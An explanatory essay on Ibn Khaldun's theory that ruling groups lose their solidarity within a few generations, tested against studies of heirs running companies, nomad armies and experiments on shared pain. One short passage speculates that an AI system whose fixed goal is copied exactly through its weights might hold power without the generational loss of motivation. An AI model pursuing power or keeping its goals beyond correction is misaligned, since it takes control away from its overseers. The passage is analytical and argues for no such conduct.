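# Ibn Khaldun's theory that ruling groups lose cohesion over generations, and whether it applies to AI systems with fixed goals

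## Ibn Khaldun and the idea of group feeling

Ibn Khaldun (1332–1406) was a historian, judge and court official from Tunis. In 1377 he drafted the *Muqaddimah* (Arabic for "introduction"), a long introduction to a history of the world that became far better known than the history itself. To explain why dynasties rise and fall, he argues that a family comes to power through the solidarity of the group behind it, and that within three or four generations the group loses that solidarity and another group takes over. Franz Rosenthal translated the whole book into English in 1958. N. J. Dawood's one-volume abridgement of that translation, Ibn Khaldun (1967), *The Muqaddimah*, keeps Rosenthal's rather stiff English terms, including "group feeling" and "royal authority", which are central to the argument.

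Ibn Khaldun knew dynasties from working for them, mostly in their bad years. Three Berber dynasties, based in Tunis, Tlemcen and Fez, competed for north-west Africa in his lifetime, and he worked for all three at various times. His family had served the rulers of Tunis for about a century, and a pretender to the throne had tortured and executed his great-grandfather, who ran the finances. While Ibn Khaldun was still a student, an army from Fez occupied Tunis, and then the Black Death killed both his parents, many of his teachers and much of the occupying army. In Fez he plotted against the sultan who employed him and spent 22 months in prison. Later he became chief minister in Béjaïa, to a sultan who had been in prison with him, and went out to collect taxes from the Berber tribes. When that sultan died in 1366, Ibn Khaldun changed sides, as he did several times in his career.

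Rulers kept hiring him partly because he got on well with the tribes, and a ruler in that region who could not get tribes to fight for him did not last long. By 1375 he had begun to tire of politics. He withdrew to a fortress in what is now Algeria, where he wrote the first draft of the *Muqaddimah* in five months. He based it on the history of the Arabs and Berbers of the Maghrib (north-west Africa). He says he did not know the East well enough to do the same for it, though he added eastern material later. So the theory started as a generalisation from one region, which had many tribes and few cities.

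Ibn Khaldun also wanted a theory to help historians judge which reports could be true. He complains that they copy absurd reports from each other because they don't know what a society can and cannot do. One of his examples is the claim that Moses led an army of 600,000. He objects that Egypt and Syria could not have supported so many soldiers, that one flank of such an army would not know what the other was doing, and that one man's descendants could hardly reach that number in four generations. To check a story about the rise of a dynasty in the same way, a historian needs a general account of how groups take power. Ibn Khaldun thought he was the first to attempt one, and called it a new science.

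### Desert life, sedentary culture and asabiyya

Ibn Khaldun begins with how people make a living. The term Rosenthal translates as "desert life" covers grain farmers in mountain villages and shepherds who move with their flocks, as well as the camel herders who go deepest into the sands. All of them live on bare necessities and, with no walls or militia, have to protect themselves. They carry weapons and sleep lightly. Sedentary culture is the life of towns, with its specialised crafts, fine cooking, good clothes and large houses. Townspeople leave their defence to a governor, his soldiers and the city wall. Who does the fighting matters more to the theory than the more visible difference in comfort.

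People who defend themselves need others who will stand by them, and this depends on asabiyya, which Rosenthal translates as "group feeling". Ibn Khaldun explains it as affection and "willingness to fight and die for each other". He says that a man with no kin beside him slips away on the day of battle because he fears that nobody will support him, while a man among his relatives stays because he would be ashamed to see them come to harm. Asabiyya is therefore a military asset, which the English phrase understates, and enemies fear a group when they see that it has it.

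Asabiyya usually comes from common descent, but it doesn't have to. A client (an outsider who has attached himself to a family and depends on it) or an ally can share in it too, because people who live and fight together come to feel the same shame that relatives feel when one of them is wronged. Eventually people forget that the client's family came from elsewhere, and its members have the same claims to protection and blood money as anyone else in the group. Ibn Khaldun writes that a pedigree is "something imaginary and devoid of reality", useful only in so far as it leads to close contact and mutual help. He is rather scornful of city families who can recite their noble ancestors but could not raise ten men to defend the family. A group therefore keeps its asabiyya only while its members live in a way that makes them need each other.

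### How a group comes to power

Ibn Khaldun explains how a band of kinsmen rises to kingship mostly in chapter 2, section 16, and chapter 3, section 1. A tribe contains several families, each with its own solidarity and ambitions. One family has to be strong enough to bring the others under it, or they will fight and the tribe will split. He compares this to the physics of his day, in which elements in exactly equal proportions do not mix, so one must predominate if they are to form a compound. The families under the leading one keep their own loyalties, but these become part of a larger loyalty that holds the tribe together.

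At this stage the head of the leading family is only a chief. People obey him because they respect him, and if they stop, he cannot force them. Ibn Khaldun defines royal authority, the next step, as "superiority and the power to rule by force". He thinks a chief who sees a chance to gain it will take it, since kingship brings wealth, pleasure and honour, and people rarely give these up to a rival without a fight. But the chief needs the group to fight for him, and it does so because of its asabiyya. This is why Ibn Khaldun claims that group feeling leads to royal authority as its goal, even though members of the tribe may not have had that goal in mind when they first defended their cousins.

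The tribe then tries to conquer its neighbours. If a neighbour is equally strong, each keeps its own territory. If the tribe wins, the defeated group comes into close contact with the victors and adds its strength to theirs. The enlarged group can then attempt larger conquests, and it keeps growing this way until it is as strong as the dynasty that rules the country.

What happens at that point depends partly on the dynasty. Ibn Khaldun calls a dynasty "senile" when it can no longer defend itself. If none of a senile dynasty's own supporters comes to its rescue, the challengers take over the whole kingdom. A dynasty that is still vigorous may take the challengers into its service, which gives them a share of power under the dynasty's name. The Turkish soldiers of the Abbasid caliphs in Baghdad had this kind of position. A tribe that has won some wealth under a strong dynasty may also settle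 for an easy life in its shadow and never try for the throne. A strong asabiyya is therefore not enough for a conquest, and the timing depends at least as much on the weakness of the rulers.

Victory also changes where the group lives. Ibn Khaldun sees cities as products of dynasties, because only a ruler can force or pay enough labourers to build one. A tribe that has won royal authority wants the rest and comfort that a city offers. Even conquerors who disliked comfort would have a military reason to move in. A rebel who seizes a walled town can hold out with few men, because the wall gives them the steadfastness that they would otherwise need from each other. So a new dynasty must control the existing cities, or build one if there are none. The walls then protect the conquerors as their asabiyya did, so they have less occasion to practise it.

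How far the new dynasty's rule extends depends largely on the size of the founding group, which has to garrison the provinces and the frontier. Once all its people are posted, further conquests would only add territory that nobody can defend. Ibn Khaldun uses this to explain why the early Arab conquests stopped after reaching Spain and western India.

Ibn Khaldun's theory can explain why a group won only if a historian can tell which group had the stronger asabiyya without looking at who won. He does give signs that could be checked before the outcome is known. One is size. Another is whether the members still live a hard life and defend themselves; between two otherwise evenly matched groups, he expects the wilder to win. A third is whether the tribe pays taxes. He says a tribe pays them only when it has resigned itself to submission, and that nobody should expect such a tribe to found a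 kingdom. But he never measures any of these signs, and he gives no rule for cases where they conflict, such as a large tribe that pays taxes and a small one that does not.

### What religion adds

The greatest conquests Ibn Khaldun knew of were those of the first Muslims, and kinship alone does not seem to explain them. He argues in chapter 3, sections 4 to 6, that religion adds a further power to asabiyya. People who share a group feeling still envy each other and compete for the same prizes. A common faith gives them a single goal and removes the jealousy. They become willing to die for that goal, while their opponents, who each want something different, fear death and desert one another.

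His evidence is two battles of the 630s. He says some 30,000 Muslims beat 120,000 Persians at al-Qadisiyya, and a Muslim army of the same size beat 400,000 Byzantines at the Yarmuk. These numbers are weak by his own standards. He warns elsewhere that chroniclers inflate the size of armies. The Byzantine figure comes from al-Waqidi, an early historian whose work he calls suspect in places, and his own introduction mentions another report of only 60,000 Persians, which would make the odds at al-Qadisiyya two to one instead of four to one. The Arabs did win both battles and take provinces from both empires, which still needs explaining, but it is hard to tell from numbers like these how much of the explanation is religion.

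Religion has a more basic role among the camel nomads, who are very loyal to their kin but rarely take orders, even from a father or elder brother. Ibn Khaldun concludes that such people can win royal authority only through a prophet, a saint or some great religious movement. Through faith they restrain themselves, though they would refuse to be restrained by a master. This lets them use their existing solidarity on a larger scale than the clan.

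Ibn Khaldun argues, though, that religion cannot take the place of that solidarity. Established rulers are hard to remove, and only the combined effort of tribes and families can do it. Even prophets, he says, depended on the protection of their own people, although God could have helped them in any way He liked. A preacher who sets out to reform the world without such a group behind him will get himself killed. Ibn Khaldun gives the example of al-Abbas, who appeared among the Ghumara, a Berber people of northern Morocco, around 1300. He gathered a following, took the town of Badis by force, and was dead forty days after he began to preach. Ibn Khaldun suggests that the authorities should give medical treatment to the mad ones among such religious rebels, punish the dangerous ones and laugh at the rest.

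The power that religion adds can also disappear. When religious commitment fades, a dynasty has only its group feeling to rely on, and some of the peoples it rules may always have had more. Until then, religion had made up the difference.

### Decline, and why AI raises the question again

Ibn Khaldun gives three main causes for the decline, which begins once a group has won power. The founders' motivation does not pass to their descendants, who never had to fight for their position and who take other people's obedience for granted. Comfort and security take away the group's toughness and its habit of mutual defence. The ruler needed his kinsmen to win the throne, but once he has it he pushes them out, keeps the glory and the money for himself, and relies on clients instead. Together these causes use up the asabiyya that brought the dynasty to power. The dynasty is then senile, and may stay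 so for years if nobody attacks it. When somebody does, it falls, and the new rulers begin the same decline.

Ibn Khaldun assumed that rulers die and that their heirs have to learn everything afresh. That may not hold for artificial intelligence. The behaviour of a present-day AI model depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, a program runs the model on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to what the developers want. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them exactly, and under the same conditions the copy will behave as the original does. If training had given the model a goal, every copy would have the same goal. A fixed goal, in the strict sense, is one that an AI system keeps whatever it learns and whoever tries to change it. Exact copying does not guarantee this, since people can retrain or replace a model,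 and nobody yet knows how to give a model a goal that is certain to stay the same. But a goal might at least outlast any human generation. If an AI system with such a goal ever held power, the failure of motivation to pass from parent to child might no longer threaten its rule. It is much less clear that the system would be safe from the effects of comfort, or from a quarrel with the supporters it depends on.

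## How each generation loses the founders' motivation

Ibn Khaldun sets out the first cause of decline in chapter 2, section 14, where he argues that prestige lasts at most four generations in one line of descent. For him, a family has prestige if the group behind the family is strong enough to make other people afraid and obedient, so a family that loses its prestige also loses its leadership.

### From the builder to the destroyer

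The man who builds up the family's position knows how much effort it took, and he keeps the qualities that made it possible. His son learns these things from him directly, but Ibn Khaldun ranks the son below the father because someone who has studied a thing knows it less well than someone who has done it. The grandson can only imitate and rely on tradition. The great-grandson, whom Ibn Khaldun calls "the destroyer", doesn't even do that. He sees how much people respect him but doesn't know how that respect came about, so he concludes that he has a right to it by birth.

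Ibn Khaldun, who had served as a judge, compares the grandson to a jurist in Islamic law who relies on his predecessors' rulings, and who ranks below one who can reason his way to a ruling himself. Such a jurist may do well until a case comes up that nobody has ruled on. Similarly, a grandson may keep up the family's customs without knowing which of them kept the followers loyal, and so which he can safely change. In chapter 3, section 15, Ibn Khaldun describes a ruler like this, who copies his predecessors as carefully as he can because he thinks any departure from their ways would destroy his power.

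People obeyed the great-grandson's family because its earlier leaders were humble with their followers and respected their feelings. He grew up taking obedience for granted, so he keeps away from his own people and looks down on them. They come to despise him in return, and they revolt. They then give the leadership to a related branch of the family, once they are satisfied with the new leader's qualities. The group's asabiyya may remain intact, since only one line has failed.

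None of this depends on comfort. In section 14, Ibn Khaldun does not mention wealth or soft living, and he applies the rule to tribal chiefs as well as to kings and city families. A chief's great-grandson could live in a tent and ride every day, and still believe that his rank was his by birth. Comfort weakens settled ruling groups too, but it is a separate cause, and a ruler who wanted to prevent both would need different remedies. Sending his sons to live rough in the desert might keep them tough, but it would not teach them what it is like to depend on followers who are free to leave.

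The heirs lack both the founder's knowledge and his motive, and Ibn Khaldun does not separate the two. A father can at least try to pass on knowledge in words, and books of advice for princes were common in Ibn Khaldun's world. The motive is harder to pass on. The founder was humble with his followers because he would have lost without them. An heir may read that humility is useful and believe it, but he doesn't have the founder's reason to practise it until somebody threatens him, and by then his followers may already have lost patience with him.

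Ibn Khaldun also gives a much weaker, general argument that prestige has to end. He says that everything in this world comes into being and decays, including minerals, plants, sciences and crafts, and that nobody except the Prophet has an unbroken noble pedigree going back to Adam. At most, this would prove that prestige ends at some point. To support the number four, he quotes a saying of Muhammad that praises Joseph as the noble son of three noble forefathers, and a verse of the Torah in which God punishes the sins of fathers "unto the third and the fourth generations". Neither is about leadership, so the number rests on his description of the four men. He doesn't apply the number strictly, and says that a house may collapse in fewer than four generations or continue into a fifth or sixth in a state of decay.

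### Three generations and 120 years

In chapter 3, section 12, Ibn Khaldun gives a second count, saying that a dynasty usually lasts no longer than three generations. This count covers the whole ruling people, not just one line of fathers and sons. The first generation still has the toughness of the desert, and its members share the glory. The second lives in comfort under a ruler who has claimed the glory for himself, and its group feeling is weaker. The third has completely forgotten desert life and needs someone to defend it, so the ruler has to bring in other men.

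Comfort and the ruler's grip on power are the main causes of decline in this account, but the passing on of experience also matters because it explains why the second generation does not lose everything at once. Its members saw the founders themselves. Ibn Khaldun, in *Empires have Their Natural Term*, an extract based on Reynold Nicholson's 1922 translation, writes that they "retain much of what they have known and witnessed". They hope to become like their fathers, or they imagine that the old virtues are still alive among them. Their children have no memory of the founders to live up to.

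Ibn Khaldun counts a generation as forty years, the time he thinks a person needs to reach full maturity. Three generations make 120 years, which the physicians and astrologers of his day gave as the natural human lifespan. He presents the dynasty as growing up, stagnating and declining as a person does. The match is rather too neat, since he calls forty years the average length of a life just after saying that a Muslim lives for sixty or seventy.

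Ibn Khaldun bases his figure of forty years for a generation on the Israelites' time in the desert. In the Qur'an, as in the Bible, they refuse to enter the land that Moses tells them to conquer, and God makes them wander for forty years. Ibn Khaldun argues that oppression in Egypt had left them too meek to fight, so they had to stay in the desert until that generation had died out and another had grown up that had never known humiliation. He concludes that forty years is the shortest time in which one generation can replace another.

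The story of the Israelites is odd evidence for a theory of decline, since they got stronger, but it fits the mechanism. If people learn courage from their own experience and cannot fully pass it on, the same should be true of meekness, so a generation that never lived under the Egyptians would not share its parents' meekness. Even if the story is historical, however, it shows only how long a generation takes to be replaced. It doesn't explain why a dynasty should last three generations rather than two or six.

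The two counts differ because they measure different things. The dynasty wears out in three generations, and the family loses its prestige in the fourth. Ibn Khaldun makes this connection himself at the end of his description of the third generation. The third generation is also similar in the two accounts. In chapter 2, the grandson imitates what his elders did. In chapter 3, the third generation still has the dress, emblems and horsemanship of its grandfathers, which deceive people for a while, though its members would run from a real attack.

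The fit is imperfect, because the grandson who relies on tradition can still lead, while the ruling people of chapter 3 have lost their group feeling by that generation. Ibn Khaldun doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps a ruling people declines faster because comfort and a jealous ruler, as well as fading memories, weaken its group feeling.

Ibn Khaldun allows exceptions to the second rule too. A dynasty may last a few years more or less than 120, or longer if nobody attacks it. The 120 years are therefore best read as an estimate of when a dynasty becomes senile rather than when it falls, which makes the figure harder to compare with how long dynasties actually lasted.

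### How the loss compounds

Ibn Khaldun gives no figures for the loss from one generation to the next, so the numbers here are invented to show how it compounds. Suppose each heir keeps 60% of the motivation of the man he learned from. The son then has 60% of the founder's motivation, the grandson has 60% of that, or 36%, and the great-grandson has about 22%. The middle column of the table shows this case. The last column shows what would happen if the founder could train every heir himself.

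| Generation | Each heir learns from the one before | Each heir learns from the founder |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 100% | 100% |
| Son | 60% | 60% |
| Grandson | 36% | 60% |
| Great-grandson | 22% | 60% |

In the middle column, the heirs all learn equally well. The great-grandson ends up with so little because his teacher had little to pass on. In the last column, the loss happens once and stays at 40%, however many heirs there are. No human family can keep this up for long, because the founder dies, but a developer who has stored an AI model's weights can go back to them instead of training each new model on the output of the last.

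The result depends heavily on the 60%. If each heir kept 90%, the great-grandson would still have 73% of the founder's motivation, and the level would not fall to 23% until the fourteenth generation after the founder. A rule of four generations therefore holds only if the loss is steep at every step. Ibn Khaldun asserts that it is steep but has no way to measure it.

The arithmetic also leaves out two things. First, heirs have experiences of their own. A prince who had to fight his brothers for the throne would know something about what it takes to win power, and his son could learn it from him, so the decline might stop for a generation or even reverse. Second, Ibn Khaldun's great-grandson not only retains little of the founder's character but also has a false belief about why people obey him, and he drives them away by acting on it.

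### Heirs who run companies

Ibn Khaldun's examples are all families he already knew had risen or fallen, so they cannot show whether heirs in general do worse. Companies offer a better test because there are many of them, they publish accounts, and only some appoint a relative when a chief executive leaves. *Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2006) used such successions to study how inherited control affects a firm.

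He collected 335 changes of chief executive between 1980 and 2001 at publicly traded American companies. All the companies were founded before 1971, and all had a large shareholder, a founder still active, or several members of one family involved. In 122 cases, the new chief executive was related by blood or marriage to the previous one, to a founder or to a large shareholder. These heirs took over at an average age of 43, compared with 51 for the other new chief executives, which suggests that the heirs had faced less competition for the job.

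Pérez-González then compared each firm's operating return on assets (operating income as a share of assets) in the three years before the change and the three years after. Both groups had started at about 14%. The return fell by 1.9 percentage points under the heirs and hardly changed under the unrelated chief executives. The gap of about two points is roughly 15% of the firms' earlier return. It remained when he compared each firm with others in its industry that had performed equally well before the change.

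The average combines two very different groups of heirs. Pérez-González divided the chief executives by whether they had attended one of the 189 most selective American colleges, according to a 1980 guide. Return on assets fell by 4.3 points at the firms of the 54 heirs who had not, or whose college was foreign or unknown, and it fell in 40 of those 54 cases. It did not fall at the firms of the other 68 heirs. College made no such difference among unrelated chief executives, presumably because they had already had to prove themselves at work.

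The heirs did worse on average, as Ibn Khaldun would expect, but more than half of them belonged to a group that showed no decline. That is hard to reconcile with an unavoidable loss. Pérez-González blames nepotism. If a firm will only consider the owner's children, it sometimes has to take one who would never have won an open competition. Ibn Khaldun's tribesmen seem to have understood this, since they checked the new leader's qualities before moving the leadership to another branch.

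Heirs might also do worse for reasons unrelated to what their parents taught them. Founders of successful companies are unusually talented or lucky, and their children will tend to be closer to the average, as the children of very tall parents are. If talent passes only partly from parent to child, the founder's advantage shrinks by a similar fraction in each generation, much as in the middle column of the table. This process stops at the average, but Ibn Khaldun's last heir is worse than average because he despises the qualities he needs. Pérez-González mentions this drift towards the average as one possible explanation for his results, along with another closer to Ibn Khaldun's, that great wealth takes away the incentive to work. His data do not show which is right, because a college record could reflect either ability or effort.

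The data also cannot show whether the loss grows with each generation, because Pérez-González does not separate the founder's children from the grandchildren. He does cite earlier work by Villalonga and Amit, who found that founding families raised the value of large American firms only while the founder was active as an executive or director, and lowered it when a descendant was chief executive. That supports the first step of the theory, from the builder to his successors, but not the later steps.

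Some evidence is less favorable to founders. Earlier researchers had found that share prices tended to rise when a founder who was still chief executive died suddenly. Pérez-González found something similar in a sample of only 12 unexpected deaths of chief executives who belonged to the founding family or held a large stake. The firm's shares did better than market movements would have predicted in 10 of the cases, and by 6.6% on average across all 12. Investors may have been hoping for a takeover, or they may have thought that the person who built the firm was no longer the right one to run it. Ibn Khaldun assumes that the qualities that win a position also keep it, but this is not obvious for a company.

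Another difficulty in comparing firms that choose heirs with firms that don't is that an owner might hand over to a son because he sees hard times coming and no outsider wants the job. Bennedsen and colleagues (2007), in *Inside the Family Firm*, dealt with this by using Danish data on the sex of the departing chief executive's first child. Firms were more likely to stay under family management if that child was a boy, and the child's sex is a matter of chance that should not otherwise affect profits. By this method, handing over to a relative lowered the return on assets by at least four percentage points, more than a simple comparison of the firms suggested. This is the best evidence that inheritance itself does harm, at least in Denmark.

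Heirs do not do worse everywhere. Researchers took nearly all the non-financial companies listed on the Japanese stock market between 1949 and 1970 and followed them until 2000. Those controlled by heirs did better than similar firms run by professional managers. One likely reason is that Japanese business families quite often adopt a capable adult as heir, which gives them many more candidates than their own sons. If that is right, a family can stop the decline by choosing its heirs well, even though the founder's experience dies with him.

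Advisers to family firms often quote a saying much like Ibn Khaldun's rule, that such firms fail by the third generation. The figures behind it usually come from John Ward's 1987 study of Illinois manufacturers, which found that only a small minority stayed in the same family for sixty years. These figures give Ibn Khaldun's theory little support. Critics object that a family that sells its company at a good price has not failed. The figures also mean little without a comparison, since most companies of any kind disappear within sixty years.

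### Heirs who rule

The direct test would compare rulers by how many generations separate them from their dynasty's founder, but no such study seems to exist. It would be difficult because someone would have to judge each ruler's ability without being influenced by how the reign ended, and chroniclers, who usually wrote for the winners, tend to find many faults in the last king of a fallen dynasty.

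Even with fair judgements, comparing generations could exaggerate a decline or hide one. The sample would include only founders who succeeded, so their sons would look worse even if they had learned everything from their fathers. The fifth and sixth generations would come only from dynasties that had lasted that long, perhaps because their heirs were unusually good. To find the effect Ibn Khaldun describes, a historian would need to compare heirs of the same generation who had spent different amounts of time with the founder, such as a grandson who grew up with him and one born after his death.

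## How luxury and secure rule weaken the ruling group

Even an heir who had learned everything the founder knew would live in greater comfort and security, and Ibn Khaldun thinks this way of life also weakens a ruling group. He describes three processes, though he usually blames luxury as if it had a single effect. People who grow up in comfort lose their toughness, because character follows habit. People who have won what they were fighting for are satisfied and stop making an effort. And people who are used to good things keep wanting better ones, until the dynasty can't pay for them. These processes usually occur together, but each could happen without the others and would need a different remedy.

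### Habit

In chapter 2, section 15, Ibn Khaldun compares people who settle down to wild gazelles, buffaloes and donkeys that humans have tamed. With plenty to eat, the animals lose their vigour and violence, and even their movements and the look of their coats change. He thinks human character depends on custom too, so a tribe that moves to fertile land loses its bravery as fast as it loses its desert habits. His example is the Mudar, a group of Arab tribes that stayed in the desert after others had settled and grown rich, and then took what the others had.

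The losses Ibn Khaldun lists in chapter 3, section 11 are great energy, the habit of plunder, and the ability to find the way through the wilderness. He does not list skill with weapons, which the ruling group keeps even when it can no longer bear hunger and long marches.

Of these processes, habit depends most on successive generations. A conqueror who moves into a city at thirty may get out of practice, but he had a hard upbringing. His children grow up with servants and become, in Ibn Khaldun's words, "too proud to look after themselves". The group's courage and asabiyya decrease further with each generation.

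Comfort can also soften a tribe that doesn't rule, as in chapter 2, section 17, where the tribe lives under somebody else's dynasty. Obedience can have a similar effect. Ibn Khaldun argues that government and strict schooling break people's spirit because the restraint comes from outside. He makes an exception for religious law, since believers restrain themselves. By this argument, townspeople would be timid even if they were poor.

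### Satisfaction

In chapter 3, section 10, Ibn Khaldun says that a people wins royal authority by pressing its claims, and that "when this purpose is accomplished, all efforts cease". The conquerors give up the tiresome work they did to gain power, and instead build castles, put in running water, plant gardens and enjoy life. These can be the same men who took the city, as brave and skilful as ever but with less reason to exert themselves. Satisfaction can therefore set in within one lifetime, perhaps within months of the victory.

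In Ibn Khaldun's account of how a group rises, every victory makes it more ambitious. He doesn't explain why taking a throne should end this when subduing a neighbouring tribe did not. Perhaps nothing larger is within reach, because the group has already spread its men over as much land as they can hold, but they still have to hold it.

The ruler himself seems to grow content rather slowly. In Ibn Khaldun's list of the stages of a dynasty (chapter 3, section 15), leisure comes third, after the conquest and a struggle to push the ruler's relatives out of power. Ibn Khaldun thinks this struggle takes at least as much effort as the conquest. The relatives may stop trying because losing their share of the rewards has left them dispirited, not because they are content.

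### Expense

Ibn Khaldun thinks the conquerors always want more comfort, even if they may be content with the power they have. Each generation wants to outdo the last in food, clothes and houses. In chapter 3, section 11, he explains how this shrinks the army. The ruler's people come to spend more than the allowances he pays them. When he tells them to pay for a campaign, they can't, so he fines them and takes their property, which weakens them further. He also has to raise their allowances, but Ibn Khaldun says tax revenue is fixed, so the ruler can then afford fewer soldiers. As luxury keeps increasing, the army shrinks a third and a fourth time, until it is as small as it can be and the neighbours attack.

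Ibn Khaldun gives no figures, so the ones in this table are invented. A dynasty collects 1,200,000 dinars a year and spends all of it on soldiers, at 12 dinars each. It then raises their pay three times, by a quarter each time.

| | Pay per soldier (dinars) | Soldiers the revenue can pay |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.00 | 100,000 |
| After one rise | 15.00 | 80,000 |
| After two rises | 18.75 | 64,000 |
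| After three rises | 23.44 | 51,200 |

Pay has nearly doubled, and the army has lost almost half its men. The ruler would need about 2,344,000 dinars a year to keep all 100,000 men.

The remaining 51,200 could be as brave and loyal as the founders, and the dynasty would still be in trouble if an enemy brought 80,000. The argument doesn't depend on new generations either, since all three pay rises could come within ten years under one ruler, although children who take their parents' comforts for granted would probably push costs up faster. It does assume that revenue cannot keep up with pay. If the country grew richer and taxes brought in a quarter more each time, the army would stay the same size.

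### Why higher taxes bring in less

Ibn Khaldun, who had collected taxes himself, says in chapter 3, section 36, that a dynasty gets a large revenue from low taxes at its beginning and a small revenue from high taxes at its end. The first rulers live simply and respect other people's property, so they ask for little. Their subjects can expect to keep most of what they earn, so they start more farms and businesses, and the number of taxpayers grows. Later rulers need more money for their luxuries and their soldiers, so they raise the old taxes and add duties on goods in the markets and at the city gates. They do this so gradually that people forget who imposed which tax and come to regard them all as tradition. Eventually, farmers and merchants compare their costs with their profits and give up. Revenue falls, and the ruler raises taxes again, thinking this will make up the loss.

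In the same invented example, suppose the dynasty's subjects earn 12 million dinars a year and pay a tenth of it in tax, which gives the original 1,200,000. The ruler then doubles the tax rate to a fifth. If his subjects carried on as before, he would collect 2,400,000 dinars, just enough to pay the original army at its new rate of pay. But if so many of them gave up work that their income fell to 5 million, he would collect only 1 million. The higher tax rate brings in less only if taxable income falls by more than half. Economists call this relation between tax rates and revenue the Laffer curve, and they still disagree about the rate at which revenue starts to fall. Ibn Khaldun had no means of finding that rate, and he assumes that late dynasties tax above it.

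Ibn Khaldun also says that when taxes are no longer enough, some rulers go into trade. A ruler can force farmers to sell to him cheaply and merchants to buy from him at high prices. The merchants then have to resell at a loss when they need cash, and those who go out of business stop paying taxes, which costs the ruler more than he made. *Excerpt from the Muqaddimah* later says that royal authority rests on soldiers and money. When money is short, rich tax collectors denounce each other out of jealousy, and the ruler takes their fortunes one after another, sometimes by torture, before turning to his other wealthy subjects.

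A decline in either foundation, money or the army, also weakens the other. A ruler who is short of money can pay fewer soldiers, and a dynasty with a weak army can't collect taxes from its remote provinces. Once both are weakening, the decline could continue even if the court stopped wanting new luxuries.

### Why luxury helps at first

In chapter 3, section 14, Ibn Khaldun says that luxury at first makes a new dynasty stronger. A prosperous people has more children, and a rich ruler attracts more clients and followers. The dynasty can afford them because its founders still spend little and its taxes bring in a large surplus. For a generation or two, the extra men can outweigh any loss of toughness. But the followers have only ever supported the founding group, and Ibn Khaldun thinks they can't keep the dynasty going by themselves once that group is gone.

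Ibn Khaldun's evidence is the growth of the Arab armies. He puts the Arabs at about 150,000 in the time of the Prophet and the early caliphs, and says that the caliph al-Mu'tasim later besieged the Byzantine city of Amorium with 900,000 men. He ridicules historians for giving Moses an army of 600,000, but defends his own larger figure by adding up the frontier militias, the caliph's own troops and all their followers. He doesn't consider how they were fed. His argument doesn't depend on the figure, since even a much smaller increase would have made the early caliphs stronger.

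This makes the theory harder to test, because a rich dynasty that grows stronger may simply be at an early stage.

### Does a hard life make better soldiers?

The belief that hard times create strong men still circulates widely as an internet meme. The historian Bret Devereaux argues against it in his blog series, ACOUP's *Collections* (2020). He concentrates on the best case for it, the nomads of the Eurasian steppe, who were probably the most dangerous fighters of their time, man for man. He attributes their success to particular skills. They hunted by shooting from horseback, and they knew how to move long distances with their herds, which also fed them on campaign.

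The forest hunters who lived near the Mongols were poorer and had harder lives, but they were never as strong in war. They could not keep herds in the forest, so they lacked horses and the skills that went with them. If hardship itself made good soldiers, the hunters should have been at least as strong as the Mongols. This comparison separates hardship from skill, which Ibn Khaldun never does, though it is imperfect because the hunters also lived in smaller groups.

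Devereaux also roughly counts how long steppe nomads ruled China, finding 98 years of complete control and about 540 years of partial control in the north over a period of 2,683 years. If each partial year counts as half, nomads held China for about 13% of that time. For most of the rest, they were shut out of the richer land to the south, and the worst threat to a Chinese state was usually another Chinese state.

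Ibn Khaldun expects wildness to decide a contest only when the two sides are otherwise evenly matched. His theory is therefore compatible with long periods without a nomad conquest and with nomad dynasties that don't last. Such cases are a good answer to the broader claim that hardy peoples usually beat rich ones.

Devereaux says that Ibn Khaldun's theory differs from the meme because asabiyya comes from the company people keep, while the meme's strong men get their strength from harsh surroundings. He is right about asabiyya but slightly too generous to Ibn Khaldun, who also says outright that desert life is the source of bravery. Devereaux's criticism of the meme applies to that claim too.

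A weaker version of the argument about habit survives the criticism. If nomads fought well because they practised every day while herding and hunting, they would get worse when they moved to a city and stopped. But training could replace that practice, and their descendants wouldn't need to be poor or uncomfortable to get it. Devereaux notes that the professional armies of farming states held their frontiers against nomads most of the time. The value of a skill also depends on technology. He estimates that states with firearms had ended the steppe's military advantage by about 1750, although life on the steppe was presumably no softer than before.

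### Does shared hardship bring people together?

Hardship might also help a group by making its members closer, even if it doesn't make them better fighters. UNSW's *shared pain brings people together* (2014) describes experiments by Brock Bastian, a psychologist at the university, and two colleagues. In the first, they randomly assigned 54 students to a painful task or a similar painless one. Across the experiments, the painful tasks included holding a hand in very cold water and squatting against a wall. People who had been in pain together felt closer and cooperated more, and Bastian suggested that this might help explain comradeship among soldiers.

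Cooperation here meant choosing high numbers in a game played for money. Each player secretly chooses a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earns the most if all choose 7, but a player who chooses a high number does badly if anyone else chooses a low one, so a high choice is a sign of trust.

FORRT's *Pain as Social Glue*, an entry in an online record of repeated experiments, lists one success and one failure by other researchers. The successful team, in Shanghai, first repeated the comparison with 75 students. It then had 117 students do painful or painless tasks, either together or alone in separate rooms. Those who had suffered together chose 5.2 on average, compared with 3.9 both for those who had suffered alone and for those who had done the painless tasks together. Pain seems to have helped only when people shared it, as Ibn Khaldun would expect. But there were only about eight groups of each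 kind, and players reacted to the lowest choice in their group, so one or two unusually trusting groups could have produced much of the difference.

*Pain as Social Glue* (Prochazka et al., 2022) repeated Bastian's second experiment and found no relevant effect of shared pain on cooperation. The original experiment had used 62 people, while the repeat used 153 Czech students and then 158 Slovak ones. The researchers registered their plan for the Slovak group in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. The laboratory evidence is therefore weak, although a few minutes of discomfort are also a poor test of what years in the desert do to a group.

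Studies of more severe hardship find that it is linked to group cohesion, though usually only modestly. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* (Whitehouse et al., 2017) surveyed 380 American combat veterans of the Vietnam War. It measured "identity fusion", a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that the line between self and group blurs. This is probably the closest thing in modern psychology to asabiyya. Veterans who had shared more painful combat experiences were more fused with their fellow veterans, but the correlation was only 0.20, so differences in experience would account for about 4% of the differences in fusion.

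The direction of the effect is also uncertain. One of the painful experiences was losing a close comrade, which can only happen to a soldier who is already close to his comrades. Whitehouse and colleagues found a stronger correlation of 0.43 among 146 members of American fraternities and sororities who had gone through hazing or similar initiations, but they asked how far the initiation had shaped the members' sense of who they were rather than how much it hurt.

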